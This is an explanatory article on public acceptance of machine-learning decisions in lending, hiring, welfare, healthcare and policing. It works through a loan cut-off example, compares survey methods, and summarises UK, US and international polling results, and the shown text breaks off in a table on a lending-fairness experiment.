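# Public acceptance of machine learning in decisions about people's lives

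## What does it mean to accept a decision made by machine learning?

Machine learning is software that derives its rules for predicting or classifying from past data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to look for disease in scans, and public agencies to search benefit claims for fraud. An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that rests wholly or partly on the output of such software. Public acceptance means people's willingness to let an institution decide in this way. Researchers gauge it by asking people how acceptable or comfortable they find a particular use and whether they support it, or by observing what they do.

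Institutions seldom need the public's consent to install a machine learning system. Gerdon (2024), in *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy*, argues that they still need a "social license", meaning that people accept what the institution does and find it in line with their expectations. Acceptance may also affect how regulators treat a technology and whether people use it. But people can accept a harmful system or reject a good one, so acceptance does not show whether a system works or treats people justly. Gerdon treats the actual effects on inequality and privacy as a separate research question.

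### One loan application

Suppose that someone applies to a bank for a small loan. The bank has records of thousands of earlier borrowers, showing their income, their other debts, how promptly they paid their bills, and whether they repaid their loans. The software uses these records to work out which combinations of facts tended to go with default, or failure to repay. This is supervised learning, in which the outcome of every past case is known. *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016) also explains it using loan repayment. The trained model then estimates the new applicant's probability of default at, say, 22%.

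To turn that number into a decision, the bank also needs a cut-off, a level of risk above which it refuses the loan. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, simulates lending with invented data, where a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. The expected profit on a loan with default probability *p* is then 300(1 − *p*) − 700*p*, or 300 − 1,000*p* dollars, which is positive only when *p* is below 30%. The bank lends to the applicant at 22%, for an expected profit of $80, and refuses an applicant at 35%, on whom it would expect to lose $50. If a default cost only $300, the cut-off would be 50%, and the bank would lend to both applicants using the same model and the same data. The cut-off therefore depends on what the bank stands to gain and lose, and somebody at the bank has to choose it.

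The scores of people who repay and people who default overlap on any realistic scale, so the bank makes errors wherever it puts the cut-off. A *false alarm* is a case that the model flags although the outcome it is meant to detect would not occur, such as an applicant whom the bank refuses but who would have repaid. A *miss* is a case that the model does not flag although the outcome does occur, such as a borrower who defaults. If the model's probabilities are accurate, then of 100 applicants with a 35% chance of default, 65 would have repaid, but the bank refuses them all. Of 100 applicants with a 22% chance, all get loans and 22 default. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better predictions can reduce both.

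Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* that the consequences depend heavily on the setting. In healthcare, a false positive can lead to unnecessary treatment and a false negative to a missed diagnosis, while in criminal justice the corresponding harms are unjust detention and a threat to public safety. The terms are easy to confuse in lending, because Wattenberg and colleagues count a granted loan as the positive result, so a false negative is the refusal of someone who would have repaid. A bank sees every default in its accounts, but it never learns that a particular applicant it refused would have repaid, and the applicant cannot prove it.

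### From decision support to full automation

A model of this kind can be used in very different procedures. In *decision support*, the system gives a score or recommendation and a person makes the decision, as when Hardt describes the predictor as an aid to lenders. A loan officer sees the 22%, reads the file, and may overrule the score. In *full automation*, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. This is already ordinary practice in parts of consumer lending. Upstart (2026), a marketplace whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated.

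The model's role varies in the same way in other fields. In healthcare, a model may mark a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist, who then makes the diagnosis. In hiring, software may reject every CV below a certain score before a recruiter opens the rest. In welfare, an agency's system may stop a payment as soon as a fraud score passes a limit, with a caseworker looking at the file only if the claimant complains.

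Many cases between the two ends are unclear, because a person can be present without deciding anything. Under the legal test in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a decision is solely automated if it has no *meaningful* human involvement. The legal blog Inside Privacy summarises the ICO's view as requiring that the involvement be active and not tokenistic. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" on two hundred rejections would presumably fail this test. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of those using automated recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is not an estimate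 for employers in general. Still, it makes opinion surveys harder to interpret, because a respondent who approves of software that "assists" a recruiter may be approving of something that works quite differently in practice.

### What surveys measure under the name of acceptance

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, the largest recent review of this research, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) cover 251 works on public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. They complain that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the words mean different things. They define acceptance narrowly, as a behavioural willingness to use AI. That definition suits a chatbot or a driverless car better than a loan decision, where the bank uses the software to assess the applicant. Most studies of algorithmic decisions therefore need other questions as well. The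 table applies six common measures to the bank's model, with questions invented for illustration.

| Measure | A question about the bank's model | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Is it acceptable for a bank to decide on loans in this way? | Whether the respondent would want it for their own loan |
| Comfort | Would you be comfortable if a bank decided on your loan in this way? | Whether the law should allow it for everybody |
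| Trust | Would you rely on the model to judge you correctly? | Whether the trust is in the software or in the bank |
| Perceived fairness | Does the model treat applicants fairly? | Which kind of fairness the respondent has in mind |
| Perceived usefulness | Does the model help to pick out people who will repay? | Who gets the benefit |
| Willingness to use | Would you apply to a bank that decides in this way? | Whether any other bank would lend |

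Fairness has the most meanings of these concepts. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) sets out four dimensions that researchers have carried over from the study of justice in organisations. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what. Procedural fairness concerns whether the process follows fair criteria, such as consistency and the possibility of revoking a decision. Informational fairness concerns explanation. Interpersonal fairness, as applied to algorithms, requires that the system respect privacy and not use protected data. An applicant could find the bank's model fair on one dimension and unfair on another, and a single question about "fairness" would not show which one affected the answer.

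People can also believe that a system works without believing that it is fair. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, blue and orange applicants are equally likely to repay, but their scores follow different distributions. If the bank applies one cut-off to everybody, orange applicants get fewer loans, and those who would have repaid do worse than their blue counterparts. Somebody could agree that the model is effective, because it finds enough good borrowers for the bank to make a profit, and still call it unfair. The Pew Research Center also found this gap between perceived effectiveness and perceived fairness among Americans in 2018. Separate cut-offs could give good borrowers in both groups the same chance of a loan, but some people would also call it unfair to hold the groups to different standards.

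Studies also show that a high score on one measure of acceptance does not reliably indicate a high score on the others. In a study reviewed by Biały and colleagues, Aljuneidi and colleagues (2024) gave people in Germany more or less detailed explanations of automated decisions by a public authority. The more detailed explanations made the decisions seem fairer but did not change people's willingness to use the system again. In Ireland, Cugurullo and Acheampong (2024) found people who were largely afraid of driverless cars but still willing to adopt them as soon as possible. In a Dutch study by Araujo and colleagues (2020), people with more general education rated automated decisions as more useful, while those with more knowledge of programming or algorithms rated them as both more useful and fairer. Neither general education nor this technical knowledge predicted how risky people thought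 such decisions were.

### How researchers find out

Nearly 60% of the works in the review by Biały and colleagues rely on surveys, and a further 12.4% on experiments within surveys. The reliability of a survey percentage depends first on how the respondents were chosen. For a *probability panel*, a research firm recruits people by random draw, for example from a list of postal addresses. Because everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, the result holds for the wider population within a calculable margin of error, though refusals to take part can still distort it. Probability panels are the right tool for estimates such as "40% of adults find this acceptable".

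An *opt-in sample* consists of volunteers, usually members of online panels who answer questionnaires for small payments. Researchers can weight the answers to match the population on age, sex and education, but not on traits they did not measure. This problem is serious for surveys about automated decisions. Araujo and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their online skills saw such decisions as fairer, more useful and less risky, and people who regularly take online surveys are probably more confident in those skills than most. An opt-in sample could therefore overstate acceptance even after careful weighting.

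Convenience samples are even less reliable as guides to public opinion. Stai and colleagues (2020) questioned 264 visitors to an American state fair, who trusted diagnoses by AI and by physicians about equally. In an online survey from the same year, Juravle and colleagues found that Americans trusted human doctors more. Sampling and wording may each explain part of the disagreement. The fair visitors were more confident in an AI diagnosis when the question indicated that AI could make one. In addition, 88% of them wrongly believed that surgical robots already operate autonomously in standard practice, which shows that the systems people imagine when they answer a survey may differ from those that exist.

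A *vignette experiment* avoids part of this problem by describing the system. Each respondent reads a randomly assigned version of a short scenario. If a human decides on a loan in one version and a computer does in another, and the text is otherwise identical, then any difference in average ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from that change. An experiment of this kind in Gerdon's dissertation varied the decision-maker and the setting (a bank, a job, prison, unemployment) and collected more than 15,500 ratings each of fairness and acceptance. Because the versions are randomly assigned, even an opt-in sample can give decent evidence of how much a feature *changes* opinion, though it remains a poor guide to how many people approve. However, respondents have nothing at stake, and a scenario draws attention to details that an applicant might never notice on a real form.

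In a *conjoint experiment* several features vary at once. Respondents might see two loan systems that differ in error rate, waiting time, the data they use and the possibility of appeal, and pick one. From many such choices, researchers calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people choose a system. Choosing forces respondents to make trade-offs that ordinary questions let them avoid, since almost everybody favours a right of appeal when they give up nothing for it. But a person who picks the better of two systems may well reject both, so a forced choice cannot establish acceptance. The calculated effects are also averages, so a minority with strong feelings can raise a feature's effect even if most people hardly care about it.

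Only a *field experiment* compares what people do when they face a real decision. A lender could tell a random half of its applicants that software will decide their case, then count how many in each half withdraw or contest the outcome. Such experiments need an institution willing to run them and to risk losing customers. Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of acceptance. Someone who needs money urgently may go through with an application to a system they resent, and a welfare claimant usually has no other office to turn to. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 works but covered only perceptions, not how people deal with AI in practice, so their review does not settle the question of behaviour.

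### Gaps in the evidence

The results of these studies are hard to combine because the studies often leave trust undefined and use "fairness" in different senses. Biały and colleagues report that the word "trust" occurs more than 100 times in the average paper they reviewed, although only around a tenth of the papers are specifically about trust, and that most studies do not define it precisely. They cite an earlier review of 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions, by Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), which found that some papers did not define trust and that many left out elements the reviewers thought essential, such as the vulnerability of the person who trusts. According to Starke and colleagues, some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" to refer only to which facts about a person go into the model, whereas social scientists generally include the consistency of decisions and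 the chance to have them revoked. Two studies that use different definitions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about fairness without contradicting each other.

The research is also slanted in its purpose. Biały and colleagues observe that much of it aims, openly or tacitly, to help AI systems get adopted or to identify what hinders their adoption. Researchers with that aim will tend to ask what would make people accept a system, and less often whether people have good reasons to refuse it.

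Most of the studies in the 2025 review concern Western and Northern countries: 28.3% deal with the United States, 9.6% with Germany and 9.2% with the United Kingdom, against 8.4% with China and 5.6% with India. Africa and South America hardly appear, and the review covered only publications in English. The imbalance is worse in research on perceptions of fairness. Of the 39 studies in the 2021 review by Starke and colleagues, 23 took place in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. The journal version (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) covered 58 studies, and the evidence still came almost exclusively from Western democracies. Some newer studies cover other countries, but not always the same kinds of decisions. Rasel and colleagues surveyed university students in Bangladesh about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants,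 none of which decides whether a person gets a loan, a job or a benefit.

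## Which uses do people accept, and which do they reject?

People's opinion of AI in general is a poor guide to their opinion of a particular use. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, a UK survey from late 2024, 63% of people were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, yet 86% thought that software for assessing cancer risk from a scan would be beneficial. To rank uses, researchers need to ask the same people about several of them in the same words, because otherwise a difference in acceptance may come from the sample or the wording of the question.

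Few surveys ask which uses people accept and which they reject, and most of those that do come from the UK or the United States. Cancer detection gets the most favorable rating in the UK survey, and police identification of suspects is popular in both countries. Software that judges welfare claims, health insurance claims or job applications is much less popular. British respondents are mildly positive about software for loan decisions and most Americans dislike it, but pollsters in the two countries asked such different questions that the gap may have little to do with nationality.

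### Eight uses in the United Kingdom

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, ran its survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They used the National Centre for Social Research's (NatCen's) probability panel. NatCen invited 5,650 panel members, and 3,513 (62%) answered between 25 October and 24 November 2024. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 222 answered by telephone and the rest online. The researchers recruited extra people who had low incomes, had weak digital skills, or came from Black or Asian backgrounds, because an ordinary national sample contains too few people from these groups to analyse separately. They then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the UK population.

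Every respondent read a definition of AI and judged eight uses. Four involved decisions about individuals: assessing cancer risk from a scan, assessing whether someone will repay a loan, assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, and facial recognition in policing. The other four were driverless cars, robotic care assistants, mental health chatbots and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. For each use, people said separately how beneficial they thought it would be and how much it concerned them.

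Police facial recognition had the widest approval, with 91% calling it beneficial and 39% concerned. The corresponding figures were 63% and 47% for large language models, 55% and 58% for robotic care assistants, 47% and 59% for welfare eligibility, 45% and 75% for driverless cars, and 36% and 63% for mental health chatbots. Seeing a benefit did not rule out concern, since at least 30% of the public must have held both views of police facial recognition (91% and 39% add up to 130%).

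The institute combined the two answers into a *net benefit score*, a respondent's benefit rating minus their concern rating. Both ratings use a four-step scale of "very", "fairly", "not very" and "not at all", according to *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report based on the same data. If "very" counts as 4 and "not at all" as 1, scores can run from −3 to +3. A respondent who finds AI for welfare eligibility fairly beneficial (3) but is very concerned about it (4) has a net score of 3 − 4 = −1. If the same person finds cancer-risk software very beneficial (4) and is not very concerned about it (2), the score for that use is 4 − 2 = +2.

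The table gives the average for each use, followed by the averages Sippy and colleagues calculated for the most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of respondents.

| Use of AI | Everyone | Left-wing third | Right-wing third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | 1.34 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 1.17 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Large language models | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loan repayment risk | above 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
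| Robotic care assistants | −0.07 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Welfare eligibility | below 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.56 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Driverless cars | below 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

More people see a benefit in facial recognition than in cancer scanning, but cancer scanning has the higher score because the score also includes concern and the strength of each answer. A score near zero is hard to interpret. Someone who finds a use very beneficial and very worrying gets 0, and so does someone who sees neither benefit nor cause for concern. The score of −0.07 for robotic care assistants could therefore mean that people have mixed feelings, are indifferent, or are divided between supporters and opponents.

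People can also rate a use as beneficial without accepting it, and a phrase such as "assessing eligibility for welfare benefits" covers both decision support and full automation. The scores are good evidence that the public sees more benefit in cancer scanning than in welfare assessment, but weaker evidence that it would agree to any particular system.

### Whose ranking is it?

People on the left and right agree almost exactly about cancer scans. They disagree most about welfare eligibility, where their scores differ by 0.8, and facial recognition, where they differ by 0.7. For welfare and loans, the two groups' averages fall on opposite sides of zero, so the claim that "the public has more concerns than hopes about AI in welfare" is false for the right-wing third. Sippy and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to concern, which is higher on the left for most of the technologies, while the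 two groups see the benefits more similarly. Welfare also divided people with libertarian views, who averaged −0.5, from those with authoritarian views, who averaged 0.2, on a separate scale in the survey. After Sippy and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, political views were still associated with scores for most uses, though the links were mostly weak.

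People in households with £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size, also had lower net scores for most of the uses. The institute found this by fitting a regression for each use, a statistical model that estimates how each characteristic is related to the net score when the others stay the same. The model also included age, sex, education, ethnicity, digital skills, whether respondents had heard of the use, and two general attitudes to technological change. The institute suggests that people with low incomes may fear unfair decisions about their benefits or loans. That is plausible, but the regression does not test it. In the analysis by Sippy and colleagues, people with higher incomes were more positive about every use, including cancer detection, so fear of losing money is unlikely to be the only reason.

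Unfamiliarity may contribute, but it does not explain the ranking either. For most uses, people who had heard of the application gave it higher scores. Only 18% had heard of AI for assessing welfare eligibility, and 24% of AI for assessing loan repayment. But driverless cars came last even though 93% had heard of them.

Concern about police facial recognition differs between ethnic groups, with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents concerned, compared with 39% of the public. Black respondents were also more concerned about the use of machine learning to assess welfare eligibility, at 71% compared with 59% of the public. The figures for Black people come from only 198 respondents, which implies a margin of error of at least seven percentage points, but Black respondents differed from the public by more than that on both uses.

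### Has concern grown?

In November 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain about 17 uses of AI for *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). They asked about six of those uses again in the survey two years later. The share of people concerned about AI in welfare eligibility had risen from 44% to 59%. Perceptions of benefit had hardly changed, apart from a slight rise for facial recognition. Because concern grew, net scores fell even for the most popular uses, from 1.58 to 1.34 for cancer scans and from 1.23 to 1.17 for facial recognition.

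The Ada Lovelace Institute treats these changes as signs of a trend, not as conclusive evidence, because the two surveys questioned different people, the samples differed in composition, and the first covered Great Britain while the second added Northern Ireland. The institute reports that concern rose for all six repeated uses, whereas NatCen counts five and excludes driverless cars. The institute's report also implies in one passage that welfare eligibility had a positive net score in 2022/23 and in another that the score was already negative. Concern about this use rose by 15 points, which is too much to be sampling error in surveys of this size, but the data do not establish that opinion turned from favourable to unfavourable.

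### American answers since 2018

Americans had faced a comparable set of questions before ChatGPT existed. In 2018, for the Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, the American polling organisation described four computer programs, all modelled on real ones:

- a personal finance score, which uses data on many kinds of behaviour to help businesses decide whom to offer loans and other services;
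- a risk score that helps decide whether a prisoner gets parole;
- a program that scores job candidates on a video of their interview;
- a program that scans CVs and forwards only those above a threshold to a hiring manager.

Majorities called all four uses unacceptable, from 56% for the parole score to 68% for the finance score. The more automated uses were not always less accepted. The CV program was the only one that turned people away before a human had looked at their case, yet 41% found it acceptable, compared with 32% for the video analysis, which only gave the employer a score.

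Pew also asked whether each program would be effective and whether it would be fair to the people it judged. For three of the programs, the answers to the two questions were similar. About half of Americans thought the parole score effective, and about half thought it fair. But while 54% thought the finance score would identify good customers, only 32% thought it fair to consumers. Almost the same share, 31%, found it acceptable. This suggests but doesn't prove that people who doubted the score's fairness rejected it even if they thought it effective.

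The objections respondents gave in their own words varied with the program. Among those who rejected the finance score, 26% wrote that collecting the data violated people's privacy, and a fifth wrote that online data do not represent a person accurately. The most common complaint about CV screening, from 36% of opponents, was the loss of the human element in hiring. Opponents of the parole score wrote most often that every individual is different (26%) or that people can change and the program may lack the best information about them (25%).

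Supporters mostly argued that the programs would work, though 17% of those who accepted video analysis said that companies may hire as they see fit. Of those who accepted the parole score, 13% did so on the condition that it would be only one part of the decision, and 16% of those who accepted video analysis set a similar condition. One supporter of the finance score, a 25-year-old woman, said it "sounds exactly like a credit card score", which she thought was unfair but accepted by people anyway.

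The ranking of uses also differed by race. Only 25% of white Americans thought the finance score was fair to consumers, compared with 45% of Black and 47% of Hispanic Americans. Among Black Americans, 61% called the parole score unfair, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic Americans.

All four of Pew's programs assessed people who wanted something, such as a loan, a job or their freedom. None helped a doctor or searched for a suspect. Majorities opposed all four, but later surveys covering a wider range of uses show that people do not reject algorithmic decisions in general. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), interviewers telephoned 1,562 randomly selected US adults in April 2025 and asked whether they would be comfortable with an AI tool in four roles. While 53% were comfortable with it helping police to identify suspects, only 30% were comfortable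 with it screening job applications, 27% loan applications and 23% health insurance claims. The margin of error was 2.5 points, so people were clearly more comfortable with police identification than with any of the screening uses, but the order of those three is not very certain.

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that Americans accept AI in policing because they see it as protecting society and not as a judgement on a person. This fits the American figures better than the British ones, since the use with the highest net score in the UK is assessing whether somebody may have cancer, a very personal judgement. Acceptance also varies within healthcare and within policing and criminal justice. In the same American poll, 59% expected AI to do more good than harm in medical advances, more than twice the share comfortable with it screening insurance claims. Rutgers University's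 *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that just 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions, fewer than the 34% who would let it assist with hiring.

Americans' general opinion of AI has since become more negative. Quinnipiac University polled again for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% now expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The public had become divided on AI in healthcare. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 80% of the 1,397 respondents would refuse a job with an AI supervisor. The comfort figures from April 2025 predate this shift and may now be too high.

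Distrust also depends on the kind of judgement a decision requires. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens in March and April how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions and to make unbiased decisions. For ethical decisions, 23% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust and 36% had none. For unbiased decisions, 32% had at least a fair amount and 29% had none.

### The same use under different questions

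The next table shows the answers on decisions about individuals. The UK figures are from the Ada Lovelace Institute's second survey, the 2018 American figures are from Pew, and the 2025 American figures are from Quinnipiac.

| Use | Question, in short | Country | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | Is it beneficial? | UK | Oct–Nov 2024 | 86% yes |
| Screening health insurance claims | Would you be comfortable? | US | April 2025 | 23% yes |
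| Police facial recognition | Is it beneficial? Does it concern you? | UK | Oct–Nov 2024 | 91% beneficial, 39% concerned |
| Helping police identify suspects | Would you be comfortable? | US | April 2025 | 53% yes |
| Parole risk score | Is it acceptable? | US | 2018 | 42% yes |
| Loan repayment risk | Is it beneficial? Does it concern you? | UK | Oct–Nov 2024 | Average net score above 0 |
| Screening loan applications | Would you be comfortable? | US | April 2025 | 27% yes |
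| Personal finance score | Is it acceptable? | US | 2018 | 31% yes |
| Screening job applications | Would you be comfortable? | US | April 2025 | 30% yes |
| Screening CVs | Is it acceptable? | US | 2018 | 41% yes |
| Scoring video interviews | Is it acceptable? | US | 2018 | 32% yes |
| Welfare eligibility | Is it beneficial? Does it concern you? | UK | Oct–Nov 2024 | 47% beneficial, 59% concerned |

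The British and American loan figures come from different questions about different programs, so they don't show that the British welcome what Americans reject. The question can change the result even when the respondents and the program stay the same. In Pew's survey, 54% thought the finance score would be effective, but only 31% thought it was acceptable. The British question about benefit is closer to the one about effectiveness, and the American question about comfort is closer to the one about acceptability. Pew's finance score also drew on people's general behaviour and not just their financial records, so the 68% who rejected it were not all rejecting a bank's ordinary credit model.

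The two American polls cannot show whether resistance has grown, because their questions differed. In 2018, 41% of respondents found CV screening by software "acceptable", while in 2025, 30% were "comfortable" with software being used for job applications. Loan and hiring software lacked majority support in both years.

### Differences between countries

International surveys mostly cover AI in general, or AI in government as a whole. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), for example, covers 25 countries but focuses on awareness of AI, concern or excitement about it, and trust in governments to regulate it. Such surveys can show in which countries people are more comfortable with AI, but not whether people in different countries would rank its uses in the same order.

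Countries differ widely in their general mood about AI. *The British reserve* (2026), a report by the polling company Ipsos on its survey of 32 countries, found that products and services using AI made 62% of people in Great Britain nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and excited 29%, compared with 51%. Only 38% of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, compared with an average of 55%. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found very high optimism in Indonesia and China in data from 2025, while Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement with statements about AI. Some of these differences may arise because people in some countries agree more readily with any statement a pollster reads to them.

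Australian polling is only a partial check on the ranking, because Australia belongs to the same anxious group. In a January 2026 poll of 2,010 adults for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 61% thought it likely that AI would improve health outcomes, but only 39% thought it likely to enhance government decision-making. The campaign favours regulation and used an online sample with quotas, but neither fact would obviously make people answer more favourably about medicine than about government. However, *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion, lists both healthcare and government services among the five areas, out of 18, where the public expects AI to do more good than harm. People may well hope that AI will improve government services and still dislike the idea of software assessing a benefit claim.

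The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has the broadest data on government use of AI. In 2025 it asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would meet six expectations (*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026). On average across member countries, 35% were not confident about any of the six, and 22% were confident about at least five. More people expected better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than fair treatment (35%), transparency (34%) or protection of their personal data (32%). In a separate OECD survey in 2024, 40% thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain.

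More than 40% of people had low confidence in government AI in Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, the Slovak Republic and the United Kingdom, while Korea and Switzerland had notably more optimists. General trust in institutions does not explain these differences. People who trust their government tend to expect more from its use of AI, but countries with many such people are not consistently more optimistic.

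## What do people think of algorithms that decide on loans and credit?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, lenders have used statistics to predict who will repay, which makes credit scoring one of the oldest statistical judgements about individuals. Yet only 24% of the UK adults whom NatCen surveyed had heard of AI being used for this purpose. Many of the rest must have been scored when they applied for a credit card or a mortgage. Nearly everyone had heard of driverless cars, which are visible and often in the news. Borrowers don't see a credit model at work, and those who know about it probably call it a credit check and don't think of it as AI.

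Few Americans think they have encountered such a model either. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 US adults from its probability panel in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Consumer Reports, which campaigns for stronger consumer protections, first told respondents that financial companies already use AI. After that, 52% thought the companies use it to approve and reject credit applications, but only 16% believed they had personally encountered an automated credit decision.

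### Fraud alerts and mortgage decisions

Consumer Reports asked how comfortable people would be with AI in eight situations. The table shows the results for the six financial ones. In the other two, 80% were comfortable with AI that finds the fastest route through traffic, and 71% with AI that recommends films. "Comfortable" combines "very" and "somewhat" comfortable, and the percentages exclude people who felt that a situation did not apply to them.

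| What the AI does | Comfortable | Very uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed | 62% | 15% |
| Opens a customer's account and fixes a billing problem (chatbot) | 35% | 32% |
| Sets a loan's interest rate from credit score, income and shopping patterns | 33% | 32% |
| Sets an insurance premium from data collected by the customer's car | 28% | 39% |
| Targets loan offers by location or social media activity | 23% | 44% |
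| Approves or denies mortgage applications | 20% | 46% |

A frozen account can cause serious trouble, so low stakes can't be the only reason people like fraud detection. Fraud detection also protects the customer's money, whereas a mortgage decision mainly protects the lender's. People's ranking of these uses doesn't depend only on the data either. More people were comfortable with AI that sets an interest rate partly from shopping patterns than with AI that decides on a mortgage, although the mortgage question mentioned no data.

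In a separate question, 39% of respondents said they would at least somewhat trust financial companies to use AI responsibly when the AI evaluates applications to help decide on them. Only slightly fewer (35%) said so when the AI makes the decisions. Trust was also 35% for rebalancing an investment portfolio, but 58% for monitoring a bank account.

Using AI does not seem to make people much more willing to let it judge them. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reports a TD Bank survey in which 55% of consumers used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier, though a change in the question may explain part of the rise. In the Consumer Reports survey, 47% of people who had recently used an AI chatbot were very comfortable with AI route planning, compared with 25% of those who had not. Only 6% of recent users and 4% of others were very comfortable with insurance premiums based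 on car data. People were wary even of AI acting for the borrower, and 74% would be uncomfortable with an AI agent that applied for credit on their behalf whenever it decided they might need more.

People who thought they had encountered an automated credit decision were less hostile than the mortgage figure would suggest. 37% felt positive about the experience, 34% felt negative, and 29% had no opinion. Of the seven kinds of encounter, customer service chatbots had the highest negative share, at 42%. These figures contradict Consumer Reports' own summary, which says that a majority of people who are aware of encountering AI in financial services report negative experiences. The credit figures don't separate people who got their loan from people who did not, and the first group was presumably happier.

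### Speed, errors and discrimination

When respondents could choose up to three main benefits of AI in finance, 41% chose faster decisions, the most common answer, although only 18% had named speed as a priority for better financial services. Lower costs came second at 34%. Just 11% expected AI to give more people access to credit, one advantage lenders could claim for a better model. Among the risks, errors came first (45%), followed by job losses (41%) and weaker data security (36%), while 28% chose decisions that are difficult to understand or challenge.

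Most people worry about bias when asked about it directly, but far fewer expect AI to make lending more biased. In a Consumer Reports survey, 75% were at least somewhat concerned that AI in finance could treat groups unfairly. Only 16% put increased bias among the three biggest risks, while 23% put reduced bias among the three biggest benefits. When asked what effect AI would have on discrimination, 26% expected more, 18% expected less, 16% expected no change and 39% were unsure. Black respondents were the most likely to name less bias as a priority for financial services, at 32% compared with 20% of white respondents.

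Most respondents supported safeguards, with 77% saying that people should be able to opt out of AI decisions on major financial matters and 58% saying that companies should monitor their systems continuously. Consumer Reports reminded respondents that they already have the right to know why a lender refused them and to dispute incorrect information. For decisions involving AI, 43% wanted the same protections, 38% wanted more and 4% wanted fewer.

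When asked what they would want if an AI error led to a denied loan or a fee, 48% of respondents chose a human review of the decision and 44% chose having the company make any necessary corrections. Respondents could choose several remedies, and many probably chose only those that mattered most to them. The 44% therefore probably understates how many people would want the error corrected, and the percentages are better for ranking the remedies than for measuring support.

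At the end of the survey, 42% felt negative about the growing use of AI in financial services and 18% felt positive. Respondents had already answered questions about bias, errors and AI agents losing their money, which may have made their answers more negative. In *AI Has Become the Infrastructure of Finance*, Consumer Reports also uses the results to argue for new rules, citing the 57% who think current laws do not adequately protect them. Another 35% were unsure, and the question did not test whether respondents knew the laws.

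### Is it the scoring, the data or the word "AI"?

People who object to "AI in lending" might be objecting to any statistical score, to the personal data it uses, or to the term "AI" itself. Consumer Reports asked people which types of personal data they would be comfortable with AI using for decisions such as loan approvals or insurance pricing. Employment history was chosen by 36%, purchase history by 22%, and social media activity, browser history and medical history by 10% each. The largest group, 40%, chose none. But the list did not include existing debts or past repayments, the core of an ordinary credit file, so those who chose none were not necessarily rejecting credit scoring.

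The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020) comes closer to separating the objections, through an experiment with real money. Participants acting as bankers chose between two strategies. Bank A judged applicants on financial information such as salary, employment and debt, and paid its banker £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information, and paid £6.50. Then 1,828 other participants, the spectators, each saw one banker who had chosen Bank A and one who had chosen Bank B, and could move money between the two at no cost to themselves. The researchers carried out the decisions of one spectator in five, chosen at random.

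One group of spectators read only this neutral description of Bank B. The researchers told the other groups that Bank B's data might be linked to gender, might be linked to ethnicity, or included social media, and that the bank might therefore offer people different amounts of credit. Later they asked everyone to make a second, hypothetical decision, supposing that Bank B's predictions were more accurate. The table shows the average amount that spectators moved from Bank B's banker to Bank A's.

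| Description of Bank B | First decision | If Bank B is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | −4p |
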